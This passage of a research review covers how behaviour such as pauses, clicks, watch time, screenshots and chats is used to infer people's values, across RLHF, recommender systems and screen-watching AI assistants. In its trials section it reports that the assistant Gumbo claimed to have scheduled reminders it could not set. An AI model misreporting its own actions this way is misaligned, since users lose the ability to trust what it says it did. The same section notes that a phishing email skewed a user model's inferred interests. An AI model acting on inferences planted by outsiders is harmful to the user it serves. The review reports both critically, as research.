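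Kaufmann and colleagues suggest comparing response times only within groups of answers that should be comparable, such as one person's answers in one session to texts of similar length. Once the software has ranked the answers, it can discard the labels it used to form the groups. This approach seems sensible, but it requires enough timed answers in each group, and it can't correct for a cause of timing differences that nobody recorded.

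Distraction is the most awkward of these problems for anyone who wants to avoid surveillance. The time a user spends on a page doesn't show whether they were thinking or had stepped away. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest tracking people's eyes to find out whether they were paying attention. That is reasonable in a laboratory with willing volunteers, but in someone's home it would mean adding a camera to interpret the timings.

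### When people contradict themselves

In the drift-diffusion model, evidence drifts towards a preference the person already has. Survey researchers have doubted since the 1960s that people always have one. The political scientist Philip Converse found that some people who answered the same political question months apart gave close to random answers, as if they had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases people care but work out their preference on the spot, and the result depends on what the question brings to mind.

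Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that both problems affect reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. In one dataset, the same person rated an AI system's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, someone rated the harm of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and the harm of a close paraphrase at 0.

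The paper sorts inconsistent answers into four types. It suggests discarding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where people construct preferences on the spot, fixing the task where it confused people, and still learning from genuine preferences that haven't yet settled. Among 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different ratings to an identical exchange, Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion and 1 as an unsettled but genuine preference. These shares describe only the contradictions, and they depend on the researchers' view of what a person could reasonably care about. For example, an annotator might have rated the reply to "Hello" differently because the whole conversation had gone well or badly.

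Averages can hide this inconsistency. Two questions about how to examine an app for security flaws received almost the same mean harm rating, 48 and 49 out of 100, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. These differences cancelled out across the group. That may not matter much to a company that wants one rule for everybody, but an assistant that serves one person can't rely on other people's answers to cancel out her errors.

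When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. They measured consistency by sorting the prompts into themes, such as privacy, and comparing how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. By this measure, someone who thinks that stealing medical records is much worse than looking up a public address would seem less consistent than someone who condemns both equally.

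The more consistent half also rated harm 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half may have removed a more lenient point of view as well as some noise. In a simulation that drew five raters at a time, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. These changes don't show that the more consistent half gave better verdicts, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the trained models.

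Their diagnostics are easier to accept than that headline figure. They recommend repeating 5 to 8% of the questions, with at least 20 others in between, asking some questions again in different words, and letting people answer "unsure". In their example, repeating 5% of the questions adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. With these checks, researchers can find unstable answers without observing anyone between questions. Collecting more facts about the annotators would probably not have replaced the checks, since age, politics, income and personality hardly predicted who was inconsistent. But a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass every test of consistency, even if the researchers meant "informative".

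The paper also recommends reviewing unusually fast answers, because people in a hurry may not have read the question. *ResponseRank* would treat the same answers as signs of the strongest preferences. Timing alone can't show which reading is right, but repeating the question as well might. In the drift-diffusion model, a person with a strong preference answers quickly and gives the same answer next time, whereas a careless person, whose barrier is low, answers quickly and often changes her answer. Slow answers that stay the same suggest caution, and slow answers that change suggest the person finds the options about equally good.

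### From two options on a screen to a donation page

In a laboratory, the clock starts when two options appear, and the participant usually has nothing to do but choose between them. At the donation page, an observer doesn't know when the decision began. The woman may have decided over dinner and opened the page only to check the charity's address. She also has more than two options. She could give $20, wait until payday or ask her sister how much the rent is. The model's two barriers don't describe that decision, so researchers would need a model with more unknowns to estimate from the same pause.

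The pauses also differ in length. Before fitting their model to the snack data, Li, Zhang and colleagues excluded any choice that took less than a fifth of a second or was more than five standard deviations slower than average. The participants were making quick, repeated judgments about food. If one of them had paused for two minutes, as someone might over a donation, this rule would probably have excluded the choice as a lapse of attention. Such experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about the long pauses an observer would be most inclined to interpret.

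The laboratory findings do support a more limited use. If the woman agreed to compare 30 pairs of charities, an assistant could reasonably treat her quick and repeated preferences as stronger than her slow ones, after allowing for how much text she had to read. It would be comparing her answers to similar questions, given within a few minutes of each other, whereas it has no similar answers to compare with a single wait on a Monday evening.

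## What recommender systems learned from clicks and watch time

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which post, video or product to show someone next, are the largest test so far of using people's behavior to learn what they want. They record choices and viewing times, as the laboratory researchers did, but from people going about their ordinary lives. Feeds built this way get people to spend more time on a platform. However, when asked about what they saw, users report being hardly more satisfied than with a simpler feed, and less satisfied with some kinds of content.

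### How a click becomes a prediction

A recommender system starts from a log of what it showed each person and what she did next. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun et al., 2026) describes the basic version, in which every item she clicked is labeled 1 and every item she passed over is labeled 0. Engineers train a model to predict these labels by estimating the probability of a click on each item. For each item, the training procedure adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If she clicked and the model had put the chance of a click at 90%, the penalty is 0.11. If it had put the chance at 10%, the penalty is 2.3. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty. The system can then estimate how likely she is to click on items she has never seen, and show her those with the highest estimates.

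Large platforms predict several kinds of behaviour at once. In April 2023, Twitter's (now X's) algorithm predicted ten, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. Researchers call such measurable behaviour "engagement".

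The two-minute threshold shows how much the labels depend on interpretation. In the snack experiments described earlier, the researchers would probably have excluded a two-minute pause as a lapse of attention, whereas Twitter treated it as engagement. The labels also omit the reason for a click, which may be interest, idle curiosity or anger. A model can therefore predict clicks accurately and still be a poor guide to what people value, just as the simulated planners that predicted moves best were the worst at recovering rewards.

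The system also influences the data it learns from. People can click only on what it shows them, and they are more likely to follow accounts it has already recommended. People who post may learn to produce whatever it promotes.

### Why longer visits can mean less benefit

Suppose a guest at a party finishes a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it. The guest may have loved the chips or been hoping the host would take the bowl away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which judges their happiness by how long they stay.

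In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item has a probability p of triggering her impulsive self, which makes her continue without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, her reflective self decides. Her reflective self gets an average value of v from each item until she has had enough, and nothing after that. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. For each item, she also gives up W, the value she could have gained by doing something else.

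The average visit then lasts

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

items, and its average benefit to the reflective self is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit that she wanted and the second covers the part that she didn't. If she expects the benefit to be negative, she stays away. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the formulas give these values:

| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items per visit | Unwanted items | Benefit per visit |
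|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (stays away) | 0 | 0 |

As the content gets harder to put down, she watches more and benefits less. Her visits are longest when p is 5/6, where she watches ten items and gains nothing overall. If p rises any further, she quits. A platform that measured only the length of visits would see them grow steadily and then suddenly stop. Kleinberg and his co-authors connect this pattern to the heavy users who announce that they are deleting their accounts.

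If nothing hooks her but her interest lasts longer (p = 0 and q = 0.9), she again watches ten items, but this time she wants all of them and gains 10. The platform can't tell these two visits apart by their length.

Removing everything tempting would not solve the problem either, because tempting content is often better. Suppose v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p rises from 0 to 1. She then benefits most from visits of about six items. A platform that maximised viewing would push her to between 14 and 15 items, where she again gains nothing.

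Engagement can mislead even when impulse plays no part. Someone whose time is worth 1 per episode might watch ten episodes of a fairly dull series, each worth 1.2 to her, and gain 2 in total. Five episodes of a better series, each worth 2, would have gained her 5. A system that counts episodes would recommend the dull series. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if no content is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable. Those conditions may roughly hold for a library of lectures, but they seem unlikely to hold for a feed that mixes family news with celebrity gossip.

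The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Choices alone can't justify that assumption, as Bernheim and Rangel argued about reversals in general. The model also assumes that the user can judge in advance how much a visit will benefit her, though she doesn't have to know why.

A click also doesn't show how much someone likes an item. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) study users who always pick the best option on offer. The platform shows two items at a time. Popular items are worth about 1 to everyone, while niche items are worth a great deal to a few people and −1 to the rest. When fans of niche items are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by showing only popular items, so it never finds out who those fans are.

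Besbes and his co-authors compare this with a policy that shows one item of each type at first and drops the niche items if the user's choices suggest she is not a fan. For a platform that cares about the future nearly as much as the present, the mixed policy reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises the average benefit by 53%. The gain depends on how much fans value niche items, and the model sets that value at 99 if one user in a hundred is a fan. Real fans may value them less, but the platform risks little engagement by occasionally offering them.

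### What users think of their feeds

Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's feed on 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it. On average, they rated the algorithm's selection very slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings varied). They rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets among the newest ones.

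Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. By that measure, people preferred the algorithm's feed, but their ratings showed only a slight preference for it overall and a preference for the chronological feed's political tweets. The political tweets that the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.75 standard deviations. This may be why they did well on engagement and badly with readers, since engagement metrics include angry replies.

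Ratings have biases of their own. Milli and her co-authors re-ranked about 20 tweets for each person by that person's ratings. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was also less hostile towards the reader's own side, but about as hostile towards the other side. Someone may want, on reflection, to hear from her opponents now and then even if she gives each of their tweets a low rating, and neither ratings of single tweets nor clicks would capture that wish.

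The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged their feeds at a single point in time. The algorithm had probably influenced whom they followed, so the chronological feed was not a fully neutral comparison.

For *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), 243 American Twitter users installed an extension in late 2023 that recorded their normal use for a week. It then restricted them to the algorithmic feed for one week and the chronological feed for another, in random order. In the algorithmic week, people loaded about 700 more tweets and made about 20 more likes, comments and retweets than in the chronological week. Their satisfaction with the platform was practically the same, at 3.21 out of 5 for the algorithmic feed and 3.23 for the chronological one.

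Some of this study's results also favour the algorithm. When the algorithmic feed linked to news, the sources were less extreme than those in the chronological feed and less likely to match the user's own politics. This is consistent with the finding about angry political tweets, because Wang and her co-authors rated the news outlets that tweets linked to, and under 4% of tweets in either feed linked to news. An angry tweet may link to a moderate newspaper or have no link.

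Participants were most satisfied, at 3.38, in the normal week, when they could use either feed and 43% of them saw tweets from both. The later drop is what we would expect if people like to choose a feed to suit their mood. But everyone had the normal week first, so the drop may have other causes, such as irritation with the extension.

Platforms have reasonable arguments for relying on engagement. Surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than behaviour does, as Kleinberg and his co-authors acknowledge. A recommendation also helps only if someone follows it. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) gives the example of a co-author who ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. Luis von Ahn, who created the language app Duolingo, argues that learning has to be as addictive as social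 media to compete with the other apps on a phone. These arguments show that a recommender has to take appeal into account, but not that appeal should be the goal.

### How much use is a failure of self-control

According to Kleinberg and colleagues, people whom experimenters persuaded to stay off social media did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song looked for self-control problems more directly in a randomised experiment, *Digital Addiction* (2022). Participants who were allowed to limit their own future screen time used their phones substantially less. The economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

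If that estimate is about right, a system that counts every minute as something the user wanted is wrong about nearly a third of them. A system that treated all social media use as temptation would be wrong more often. The estimate is also an average, so any particular person may be far above or below it.

The gap between what people want from a feed and what they respond to also appears when they design one. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. Each had a minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts based on how much posts like these belonged in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but showed no such preference when they scrolled.

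In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants built an ideal feed from 15 posts for an imaginary user, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their Facebook engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly generated feeds did. This suggests that participants deliberately moved some popular posts down, since ignoring popularity would have produced about as much overlap as chance.

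The study gives little evidence of how common such a gap is, because the researchers screened out people who didn't show one. It also doesn't measure how far a real feed departs from its user's values, because the engagement feed was the same for everybody. The participants were also deciding what someone else should see, and people may be stricter about other people's news than about their own. Even so, four of the 20 built feeds much like the engagement feed. Two were deliberately thinking like a social media company, and two wanted trustworthy news but couldn't tell which outlets to trust.

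In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design is addictive, citing features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. It argued that the app constantly rewards people with new content, which fuels their urge to keep scrolling and puts them on autopilot. TikTok denies the preliminary findings, which do not settle whether the company broke the law. The Commission's concern fits Kleinberg's model, in which autoplay makes people more likely to keep watching without deciding to, and the longer viewing then looks like stronger interest.

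### Asking a few questions to interpret the behaviour

Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest surveying people to find out what engagement means on a particular platform. After some visits, the platform would ask people how worthwhile their time had been and compare the answers with the length of the visit. In the model, benefit eventually falls as visits get longer if the content's hold on people tends to outlast their interest (p is greater than q), and eventually rises if their interest tends to outlast its hold. A fairly small number of answers could therefore show whether to trust a much larger record of viewing times.

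A platform could also suggest a break, which would give people who are only hooked a chance to leave without stopping anyone who still wants to watch. If many people leave at that moment, the platform learns that its content is hard to put down, and it has also helped those people. The only new data it collects about each person is that they left.

### Separating enrichment from temptation

Anwar and colleagues try to measure temptation by comparing what people choose with how they rate it. In their model, each item has an enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation, which is its immediate pull. She chooses the item with the highest choice score:

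choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much weight she gives to enrichment. Her rating depends on a similar score, but with a larger λ, because people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it. Suppose λ is 0.25 when she chooses and 0.75 when she rates:

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
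|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Thriller | 4 | 9 | 7.75 | 5.25 |

She watches the thriller but would rate the documentary higher. A system that knew both scores and both values of λ could calculate each film's enrichment and temptation. In practice, a real system has to estimate all of these at once from many people's choices and ratings.

The method then recommends whatever will give her the most enrichment on average, allowing for the chance that she ignores the recommendation. Suppose she would watch the documentary 10% of the time if it were recommended, and a popular science show with an enrichment of 6 60% of the time. If she would otherwise scroll through something worth 2, recommending the documentary yields 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6 on average, and recommending the show yields 4.4. But if she would otherwise revise for an exam, which is worth 9 to her, the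 documentary yields 8.9 and the show only 7.2, so the system should recommend the documentary or nothing at all.

Anwar and his co-authors tested the method with MovieLens, which contains 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. The method's recommendations produced more enrichment than those based on ratings or clicks alone. But MovieLens does not record what people saw before they chose a film, so the researchers simulated the clicks. They also assumed that temptation does not affect MovieLens ratings, and they treated their own method's estimates of enrichment and temptation as the true values. The test therefore shows that the method works in a simulation where its assumptions hold and tastes in films are realistic.

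The method's central assumption is that people are more reflective when they rate than when they choose, which is plausible but won't hold for everyone. Someone may give five stars to a film she thinks she ought to admire, and the method would then overestimate how much she values it. It would also treat her real enjoyment of thrillers as temptation and steer her away from them.

### Using the decision to come back

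*System-2 Recommenders* (2024), by Arpit Agarwal and colleagues, instead models when users return to a platform and uses this to judge whether the recommendations served them. This approach fits the two-self model, in which the impulsive self can prolong a visit but only the reflective self decides to begin one. The approach assumes that people return deliberately, but as Zou and colleagues point out, they may also return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no good alternative.

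Even a deliberate return reveals little about one person. In the table of visits above, the user keeps returning as long as she expects to gain something, whether 5 per visit or 1. A platform can learn more from many users because they have different alternatives. As visits become less worthwhile, those with the best alternatives leave first, so the number of users falls gradually. Someone observing a single user might notice no change until she stops visiting.

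Zou and his co-authors also judge recommendations by whether people return, but change what the system learns from each click. They define hesitation as being unsure whether a recommendation is interesting, and tolerance as going on to spend time on it and finding that it isn't. In a survey of Chinese software developers and other readers of a programming site, 94% of 5,556 respondents had hesitated over a recommendation. In a second survey, 59% of 2,879 respondents said they felt frustrated or felt they had wasted their time when they looked at something for a long while and then found it uninteresting.

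The system can't observe these feelings, so it infers them from how much of a video someone watches. If she clicks on a video but watches a smaller share of it than she usually does, the system counts the click as tolerance. One version then trains as if she hadn't clicked, while the other keeps the click as a positive example but reduces its weight according to how far her viewing fell below her usual level.

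The researchers tested both versions on a Chinese video platform in 2024, with four groups of 80,000 users for a week each. The share of users who came back the next day rose by between 0.15% and 0.67% in all four groups, while time on the platform fell by between 1% and 2% in three and hardly changed in the fourth. The drop in time is encouraging, because a change that only made the app harder to put down would probably have increased it. The daily changes in the return rate ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%, so none of the four averages is convincing by itself. The increase across all four groups is better evidence, but each test lasted only a week and nobody asked the users whether they were more satisfied.

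The definition of tolerance is also rough. It compares each video with a person's own average, so some of her viewing nearly always counts as tolerance, even if she enjoyed everything she watched. For online shops, Zou and his co-authors count any click as tolerance if it doesn't lead to a purchase, a saved item or an addition to the basket. By that rule, the woman who opened the donation page on three evenings tolerated the charity three times and was not really interested in it. That would be wrong if a lack of willpower, a missing fact or looking after her child kept her from donating.

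### What a user has to do to correct a feed

Users can try to teach a recommendation algorithm by ignoring what they don't want more of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how much foresight this takes. For example, someone opens a music service to hear calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening. She can decide whether to start on a recommendation, but after that her impulses determine how long she listens. The service earns more the longer she listens, so it has an incentive to recommend the singer.

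If she refuses the singer's songs, the algorithm gradually learns that she wants calm music, but in the meantime she gives up songs that she would have partly enjoyed. Whether this is worth it depends on how far ahead she looks. When other users' tastes have already tilted the algorithm towards the singer, she will hold out only if the number of future recommendations that she takes into account is greater than

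b / (b − a)

where b is what calm music is worth to her and a is what the singer is worth. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, she has to look more than five recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth 9.5, she has to look more than 20 ahead. Anyone less patient does better, by her own short-sighted calculation, to accept whatever comes, and the algorithm then has no reason to change.

A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even though pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose pressing it takes 1 away from the value she gets, and the singer's songs keep her listening twice as long as calm music does. In the first example, she then needs to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead instead of five. The button helps because she can send a message without giving up listening. The nuisance helps make the message believable, since people who like the singer have no reason to put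 up with it. Where the service allows it, she could also send the message by saying in words what she wants it to play.

Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm correctly infers their strategies. The model has not been tested on people. Real users often don't know how a platform will interpret what they do. One participant in Kim's study said that liking a single conspiracy post had brought a flood of similar posts. Someone who doesn't know which actions affect her feed may correct it by accident or make it worse.

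### From a platform to an assistant for one person

An assistant that works for one person and carries no advertising would have no reason to waste her time, but it could still make the same mistake as a platform. Kleinberg and his co-authors give the example of a browser plug-in that re-ranks a feed purely for the user's benefit. If the plug-in has only her activity to go on, it too has to favour whatever she engages with most, because it can't distinguish a long evening she enjoyed from one she regretted.

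The platform studies are less helpful for estimating how often such an assistant would misjudge a person's values. They mostly concern posts and videos, which people consume by the dozen and often without much thought. People take longer to choose a charity or reply to a sister, and they are more likely to know what they think about it. Their behaviour may therefore reflect their values better there than on a feed, but an assistant would also see far fewer examples of it.

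Some of the platforms' methods depend on having many users. The video platform needed groups of 80,000 people to look for changes of less than 1%, and even then the results were uncertain. An assistant has one user and nobody to compare her with. If she uses it a little more after an update, she may like the update, or she may have had a busier week.

An assistant could know much more than a platform about what else she might be doing. That matters in Anwar's method, where the same recommendation is helpful if she would otherwise be scrolling aimlessly and harmful if she would otherwise be revising for an exam. To learn this by observation, the assistant would have to track what she does outside the app. It could instead ask her in the morning whether she has an exam to revise for.

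## Trials of AI assistants that infer values from screens and conversations

An assistant that could see a person's whole screen might know, without asking, that she had an exam to revise for. Researchers have recently used large language models to build such assistants, which can turn screenshots, emails and chats into statements about someone, such as "is unhappy with their job". In several small trials, people judged roughly three-quarters of the statements about themselves to be accurate. It is harder to tell how many of the statements about motives and values were true, because the main evidence is that the person agreed with them.

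### How a General User Model works

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called a General User Model (GUM), which builds a description of a person from whatever appears on her computer. When she types or clicks, it takes a screenshot, and an AI model that can read images transcribes the screen and describes what she did. A language model then writes what this suggests about her as a short statement (a proposition) and gives it a confidence score from 1 to 10. It also estimates how soon the proposition will go out of date, because being a PhD student, for example, lasts longer than eating ice cream.

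The program next retrieves earlier propositions on the same subject, and the language model revises them in light of the new one. In the paper's example, the GUM first records that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing, then that the user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, each with a confidence of 6. It merges the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. Two observations are weak evidence for such certainty. The word "distracted" also implies a lapse, which the screenshots alone couldn't show, although the paper's first author admits to the habit.

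If new evidence contradicts an old proposition, the program can lower its confidence in that proposition, and by default it stops using the proposition if confidence reaches zero. This works well when someone has changed her mind. But if she goes back and forth, both propositions may be true, and the program will lose the conflict between them unless the revised wording happens to describe it.

Before any of this, a privacy audit determines whether each observation should go into the model. It applies the test of contextual integrity, using information already in the GUM to estimate whether the user would want to share the observation. If a professor has never shared a password with anyone, for example, the audit should block the one he types into his bank's website. The program still has to read the password before the audit can reject it, so the audit limits what the system keeps and infers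 but does little about what it observes. The audit also infers people's privacy wishes from their behaviour, and those inferences can be wrong too. One participant was uncomfortable that it had let through inferences on sensitive topics, apparently because the participant had discussed those topics with other people.

Shaikh and colleagues also built an assistant, Gumbo, which uses the GUM to offer help that nobody has asked for. For each possible suggestion, a language model estimates the probability P that the user would value it, the benefit B if she does, the cost F of bothering her for nothing, and the cost M of staying silent when she would have wanted help. Gumbo interrupts her if speaking has a better expected result than silence, which works out as

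P > F / (B + F + M)

Suppose Gumbo were deciding whether to remind the woman at the donation page, with B = 2, F = 3 and M = 1. It would remind her only if it put the chance that she would welcome the reminder above 50%. This is a sensible way to weigh pestering someone who meant what she did against ignoring someone who wanted help. But a language model guesses all four numbers, so if the model mistakes doubts about the charity for weakness of will, the formula's result will reflect that mistake.

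### What people thought of their own models

In the first test, 18 people, most of them from a university, gave the program their last 200 emails and then judged some of its propositions. On average, they rated 76% of the propositions accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence score. A version without retrieval scored 73% and one without retrieval or revision scored 74%, so these steps made little difference to accuracy.

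Shaikh and colleagues argue that the extra steps mainly improve the confidence scores. They measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 if the proposition was accurate and 0 if it wasn't), so lower is better. The full program scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 without retrieval. But a program that gave every proposition a confidence of 76% would have scored about 0.18. The full program did barely better because it gave accurate propositions too little confidence. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence in an assistant that acts on its guesses, but it makes the scores less useful for telling good inferences from bad ones.

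Participants also flagged 7 of 180 propositions as violating their privacy. One person was surprised that the program had named some of her friends. Three of the seven came from a participant whose GUM had learned from a phishing email and listed the scammer's subject as one of the participant's interests. Anyone who can email a person can therefore change what such an assistant infers she cares about.

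In the second test, five people let Gumbo watch their screens for five days. It spent the first day only learning, then began making suggestions. Participants judged 79% of the sampled propositions accurate and rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. For one participant, Gumbo planned a move across the country, working back from the moving date and allowing for the budget. About a fifth of its suggestions were promising but poorly executed. It told one participant that it had scheduled reminders, though it could not. Its confidence ratings for the propositions had a Brier score of 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by giving every proposition a confidence of 50%.

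Gumbo made good use of pauses at least once. A participant liked to watch other people play video games, and Gumbo inferred which characters interested him from where and for how long he paused the video, and which parts he replayed. It then recommended other players who used the same character, and he watched some of them. A wrong guess would have done him very little harm.

The paper's example of a stalled edit is less convincing. A GUM can supposedly recognise that someone is struggling with a collaborator's comments because she repeatedly starts to edit a draft, stops, and switches to reading related work. But she might be following up a reference the collaborator recommended. Shaikh and colleagues measured accuracy across all kinds of propositions together, so their results don't show how often a GUM's inferences from stalled edits are correct.

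In the trial, Gumbo also helped a participant end something close to a lapse. The participant had long kept a podcast at the top of a to-do list, on an adviser's recommendation. Gumbo suggested it and outlined how it related to the participant's research. The connections were "total garbage", but the suggestion prompted the participant to listen and then spend hours on the subject. The to-do list revealed the lapse because the participant had written the intention there.

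In another case, Gumbo may have encouraged someone to give in to temptation when it offered to help them discreetly watch a college sports match during working hours. Shaikh and colleagues recognise the problem, joking that an accurate model might help someone cancel meetings with an adviser to make time for ice cream. They disagree among themselves about whether that would serve the person's real self.

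Propositions about values and abilities got the most mixed reactions. One participant felt "validated" when the program noticed stress over unread emails, while another found such statements judgmental. A third participant wanted to hide anything about their abilities, even if it was true, and see only the suggestions. Two people sometimes forgot that the program was running, but another was aware of it for all five days and found it "kind of scary".

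### From behaviour to motives

A GUM mostly describes what someone does and knows. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, try to work out why they do it. In their program, a language model groups observations from a single day that repeat a pattern or seem to contradict each other, and suggests a motive for each group. It then groups the motives from different days in the same way. An observation can belong to several groups. For example, juggling administrative tasks may suggest that someone takes on too much when it is grouped with volunteering for extra duties, but procrastination when it is grouped with leaving important work unfinished.

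This makes reversals a main source of evidence. In one example, a user called Amy asks ChatGPT to make a paper more theoretical, then rejects the result as "too pretentious". The program treats this as a conflict between two values, and concludes that she wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible. But she may just have disliked that draft. Comparing several days helps rule out a one-off, but even if she does the same thing every week, she may just have a habit of asking for more than she wants.

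Nine people let the program record their screens for at least four days and gave a total of 174 ratings to its statements and a GUM's. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the program's statements much higher than the GUM's for revealing something important about who they were (1.17 against −0.37), but somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method adds depth without sacrificing accuracy, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. But with so few ratings, the results are compatible with anything from no loss of accuracy to a loss of about 0.9 points.

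Some of the mistakes were about what was good for the person. The program treated one participant's cooking with friends as a problem for his research. He began to wonder whether he cooked too much, then decided that cooking and research did compete for his time but that nothing was wrong with that. An assistant acting on the program's conclusion would have treated something he valued as a temptation. Another participant found several statements skewed because the program had observed her only during spring break.

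Zhao and colleagues tested whether such statements lead to better help. Twelve other people rated 140 actions that an assistant proposed for their own tasks. The assistant based half of the proposals on the inferred motives and half only on facts about the task. For example, the program had inferred that a woman writing a report on AI and social media browsed social media to cope with difficult work. Using that motive, the assistant proposed dividing the report into small steps with planned breaks, while using only the task facts, it proposed an outline. People rated the actions based on motives higher for meeting their underlying needs (4.60 out of 7, against 3.84) and equally high for immediate usefulness. Most of these ratings were of proposals. The assistant tried to carry out some of them and completed 72%, and participants rated the quality slightly below neutral.

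### Values from a month of conversation

The trials above had no measure of a person's values to compare with the program's conclusions. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) used a standard questionnaire in which people rate how well 57 descriptions fit them on a scale from 1 to 6. The answers give a score for each of 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. Twenty people in their twenties filled it in and chatted for about a month with an AI companion called Day, which was not instructed to ask about values. A language model then read each person's chats and answered the questionnaire on that person's behalf.

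It gave exactly the same answer as the person 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. If two people answered at random on a six-point scale, they would match 17% of the time and come within a point 44% of the time. Even that comparison is generous to the model, because people agree on many values, and it can score well by guessing what most people would say. A measure that corrects for chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, gives a less flattering picture:

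| Value | Within one point | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Wealth | 49% | 0.11 |
| A safe and stable society | 54% | 0.08 |
| Thinking for oneself | 75% | 0.01 |

The model's estimates of how much participants valued thinking for themselves were usually close to the participants' own ratings. However, the estimates hardly distinguished one participant from another, probably because nearly everyone rated this value highly. Each row is based on only about 60 answers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

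Several errors came from reading too much into what people did or didn't mention. One participant had rated a secure and stable country at 5, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. The model gave another participant 2 for wealth, though he had rated it 5, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. A third had rated care for nature at 5 and the model gave her 2, which she accepted as fair because she did little about it. But a person can value something without acting on it, so her first answer may have reflected her values better than the model's score.

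Conversation has an advantage over screenshots because people sometimes explain their hesitations. One participant told Day about a referral for a well-paid job in finance. The participant disliked preparing for it, put off applying, and missed the deadline, but still thought the money could have helped environmental causes. A log of the unfinished application would have shown the delay but not how the participant felt about the job.

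The participants also compared two charts of their values, one from their questionnaire answers and one from the model, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the questionnaire chart. Some of the other five said they had misread questions or stuck to the middle of the scale, so the questionnaire is an imperfect standard too.

In another test, the model answered personal questions in the participant's voice, and participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer sounded like them. Answers based on the month of chats averaged 4.83, only slightly higher than the 4.62 for answers based only on the 19 scores from a questionnaire that took about 20 minutes.

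### Showing people what their chats reveal

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, adapted the GUM to work on exported ChatGPT conversations and showed 18 regular users what it inferred about them. Each person rated about 12 inferences, half that had stood out to them and half that the program had flagged as especially sensitive. Participants judged 77% of the 215 inferences accurate. The inferences weren't chosen at random, so that figure may not hold for everything the program inferred.

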